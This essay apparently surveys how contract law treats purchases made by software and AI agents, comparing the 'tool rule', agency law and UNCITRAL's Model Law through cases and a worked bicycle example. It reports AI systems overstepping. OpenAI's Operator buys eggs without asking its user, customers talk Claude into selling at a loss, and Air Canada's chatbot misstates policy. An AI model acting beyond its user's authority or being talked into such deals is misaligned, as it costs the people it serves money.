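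The United Nations Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts, adopted in 2005, has a similar provision. Under Article 12, the lack of human review is not by itself a reason to refuse to enforce a contract made by an automated system. The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, had already decided that such systems do not resemble sales agents. *Legal aspects of electronic commerce* (2006), UNCITRAL's explanatory note, explains that agency principles can limit a principal's liability when an agent behaves faultily, but the commission thought that the person for whom a computer was programmed should be responsible for every message it generates.

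Chopra and White want agency law to apply because they expect it to protect users from some of their software's mistakes. UNCITRAL expected the same effect but rejected agency law because it thought users should not have that protection.

UNCITRAL adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. The UN General Assembly recommended it to all states that December, but it has no force in a country until the legislature enacts it. Unlike UNCITRAL's earlier texts on the subject, it expressly covers systems that can produce different outputs from the same input, as many AI systems do.

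Under Article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute a system's actions. If they have not, an action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. In the accompanying guide, UNCITRAL (2025) lists factors for identifying that person, such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The guide describes automated systems as tools "with no independent will or legal personality", but adds that Article 7 is not meant to displace the law of agency.

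The drafters also offered states an optional Article 8 for unexpected actions. Under it, the other party cannot rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. A seller offered $28,000 for a used bicycle should know that something has gone wrong, but one offered $350 has no reason to suspect it.

### Contracts made by machines

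Courts enforced contracts made through machines long before these statutes. Seng and Tan trace the practice to *McCaughn v American Meter Co*, a 1933 American case about a meter that dispensed gas when a customer inserted a coin. The court held that the meter brought about a sale "without any working human agency". In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held that a driver had made a contract with a garage when a machine at the entrance issued a ticket. Neither court treated the machine as a legal agent, so neither needed to compare it with a minor.

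In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a Singapore case, a trading program bought cryptocurrency at prices that no one had approved individually. A fault on Quoine's trading platform had produced rates about 250 times better for B2C2 than the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, but the Court of Appeal held that the contracts were binding. One judge dissented, reasoning that Quoine's mistake should have released it from them.

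The majority decided whether B2C2 had known about the mistake by asking what its programmer knew. This test works for a program that always responds to the same prices in the same way, because the programmer chose the responses. It is harder to apply to an AI agent that settles on $350 after an exchange of emails, since neither the mother nor the developer chose that figure. UNCITRAL explains that it considered a rule for its Model Law on whose state of mind should count, but left the question to judges.

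Chopra and White claim in their book that the tool rule has led American courts to inconsistent results. In one case they cite, a court would not hold a coin locker company responsible for a missing parcel. In another, a deposit in a bank's night box did not create a contract with the bank. Seng and Tan answer that neither result depended on the use of a machine. The locker company was not liable because it did not have exclusive control of the parcel, and there was no contract with the bank because the deposit was only an offer that the bank had not yet accepted.

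More recent disputes involve software that customers can persuade. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) describes a small shop that the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run in 2025, where customers persuaded Claude to sell goods at a loss. The paper also describes a business owner who chose to honour the wrong prices quoted by the business's software, which left nothing for a court to decide.

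Air Canada did contest a claim of this kind. Its chatbot had told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this, treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and ordered compensation. It based the award on negligent misrepresentation (carelessly giving someone false information), not on agency law. The tribunal described the chatbot in terms close to the tool rule, but did not decide whether software can commit its user to a contract.

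### When the software pays $350

In their 2004 paper, Chopra and White compare the theories by asking who bears the loss when software behaves erratically. Suppose the mother sets a limit of $300, the software agrees to $350, and she has had no other contact with the seller. Their comparison gives these results:

| Theory | Must the mother honour the purchase? | Who else might have to pay? |
|---|---|---|
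| Tool rule | Yes | The software's designer, if she has a claim under a contract or product liability law |
| Legal agency without personhood | No, unless the software had apparent authority | The designer, if the seller has a product liability claim |
| Legal personhood | No, unless the software had apparent authority | The software, for breach of its warranty of authority |

Chopra and White add that lawmakers could soften the tool rule by adding a reasonableness test. The law of mistake and the optional Article 8 now have a similar effect. They would release the mother from a purchase at $28,000, and from one at $350 if the seller had learned of her limit from the software. The tool rule is therefore stricter than agency law mainly when the seller has no reason to suspect a mistake.

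Even then, agency law may bind the mother. The software writes from her email account and pays with her card. A court might decide that, by giving it access to both, she led sellers to believe it could agree to a price, which would give it apparent authority. If she saw the receipt and decided to keep the bicycle, she would also ratify the purchase and have to pay under any of the theories.

If the software had no apparent authority and she wants to return the bicycle, the theories do give different results. One argument for the tool rule is that she chose the software and could have given it a card with a $300 limit, while the seller could not see her instructions. But the same points apply when she sends her son with too much cash, and agency law still lets her refuse his $350 deal. Supporters of the tool rule need to explain why a seller deserves more protection when he deals with software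 than with a boy.

One possible reason is that a boy's age prompts the seller to ask whether he may settle the price alone. An email from the mother's account doesn't prompt that question, and the seller may not know that software wrote it. This reason is weaker if the software identifies itself, since the seller can then ask the mother to confirm.

### Three kinds of error

Chopra and White argue in their book that the tool rule also puts losses on the wrong people. They distinguish three kinds of error, which Seng and Tan describe in order to answer them:

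- A specification error is a mistake in the user's instructions. The mother types $3,000 instead of $300, and the software spends $2,000.
- An induction error occurs when the software uses its discretion to make a contract that the user did not authorise and objects to. Told to find a decent bicycle at a sensible price, it buys a racing bicycle for $900.
- A malfunction error is a fault in the software or hardware that stops the user's instructions from working. The mother enters $300, but a bug deletes the limit.

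The book applies these three kinds of error to eBay's automatic bidding, in which a user sets a maximum and eBay's software bids up to it. Chopra and White treat the user as the principal and eBay as the operator. They would make the user bear the loss from specification errors. The loss from an induction or malfunction error would fall first on the user or the other party, who could then recover it from eBay, because eBay has the most control over the software. They base this on the rule that makes employers liable for wrongs their employees commit at work. Under the tool rule, they say, the user would be primarily liable for all three kinds.

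Seng and Tan reply that this assumes there is only one piece of software. An eBay auction involves at least three. One conducts the sale for the seller, another bids for the buyer, and a third matches the bids and completes the transaction for eBay. If each is the tool of the party it serves, the buyer and seller bear the losses from their own specification and induction errors, and eBay bears the losses from malfunctions because it developed and operates the whole system. This allocates the losses sensibly without treating software as a legal agent.

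This answer works well for malfunctions on a platform that one company controls. It works less well for the bicycle, because no platform connects the mother's software to the seller, who answers his own email. If a bug deletes her limit, under the tool rule she must pay the seller and then try to recover the money from the software company. UNCITRAL's Model Law leaves that claim to other law, and her chances may depend on the terms of service she accepted.

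The reply is also weaker on induction errors. Seng and Tan's examples are a seller who forgets to restrict where an item may be sold and a buyer who picks the wrong auctioneer. Both are mistakes by people, so they do not show who should pay when the mother's instructions were reasonable and the software used its discretion badly. Chopra and White would let her recover from the operator, whereas Seng and Tan would leave the loss with her.

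It can be hard to tell an induction error from a malfunction in an AI agent. In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a *Washington Post* columnist, asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for $31 without asking him first. The software may have wrongly inferred that he wanted to buy them, which would be an induction error, or a safeguard that should have made it ask may have failed, which would be a malfunction. Under Seng and Tan's scheme, Fowler would bear the loss from an induction error and OpenAI the loss from a malfunction. Agency law would not avoid this technical inquiry. Seng and Tan point out that a court may also need to understand the software to decide whether it stayed within its authority.

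### Using parts of agency law

Scholz rejects the tool rule for a different reason, doubting that existing contract law can find a company's intention in an algorithm's decision that the company could neither predict nor explain. Courts could obscure this problem if they relied on the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* to enforce the resulting contracts merely because they are electronic. Scholz proposes requiring the company to have authorised or ratified the contract, which would give it a reason to monitor its algorithm.

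Scholz cites a 1992 federal decision as evidence that courts can depart from the tool rule. The court held that a formula for rating the safety of trucking companies was more than a tool because it weighed the factors that determined each rating. But the dispute was about whether the government had to disclose the formula, so the decision offers little guidance on who is party to a contract.

Agency law does not always favour the principal. Scholz applies it to the DAO, an investment fund that ran on computer code. In 2016 a hacker exploited the code to take investors' money. Scholz concludes that if the fund was the investors' agent and could bind them through its code, they should not be able to recover the money from the hacker. That outcome is at least as harsh as any that Chopra and White feared from the tool rule. It depends on how much authority the investors gave the code, and Scholz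 assumes that they gave it a great deal.

In a 2024 essay, the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin also call AI programs agents ("risky agents without intentions") but do not claim that they are legal persons. Because a court cannot ask what a program intended, Ayres and Balkin would judge its behaviour by objective standards such as reasonable care, and hold the people who design and use it to those standards. This approach suits harms such as defamation better than contracts, because a mother who took every reasonable precaution might not be negligent but could still owe the seller $350.

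Desai and Riedl use agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve, such as how to keep an agent within its authority. They do not think courts should apply it directly to software. Software usually buys things by sending requests to other programs through an interface, and the interface can refuse requests that break a rule. If the mother's payment service rejects anything above $300, the $350 purchase never happens and nobody has to decide who bears the loss. Desai and Riedl argue that such controls may be stronger than the law's ways of disciplining human agents, which mostly take effect after the damage is done.

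A spending limit cannot replace judgement when instructions are vague. Desai and Riedl describe an assistant who must get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant pays $150 for a courier, although others charge $100 and $75. Under agency law, the assistant probably had authority to do this, because it was reasonable to believe that the employer would accept the cost. Desai and Riedl would train software that has to make such choices in the duty of loyalty, which they say computer scientists have neglected. They would also have the software explain its actions so that users can prevent or correct mistakes.
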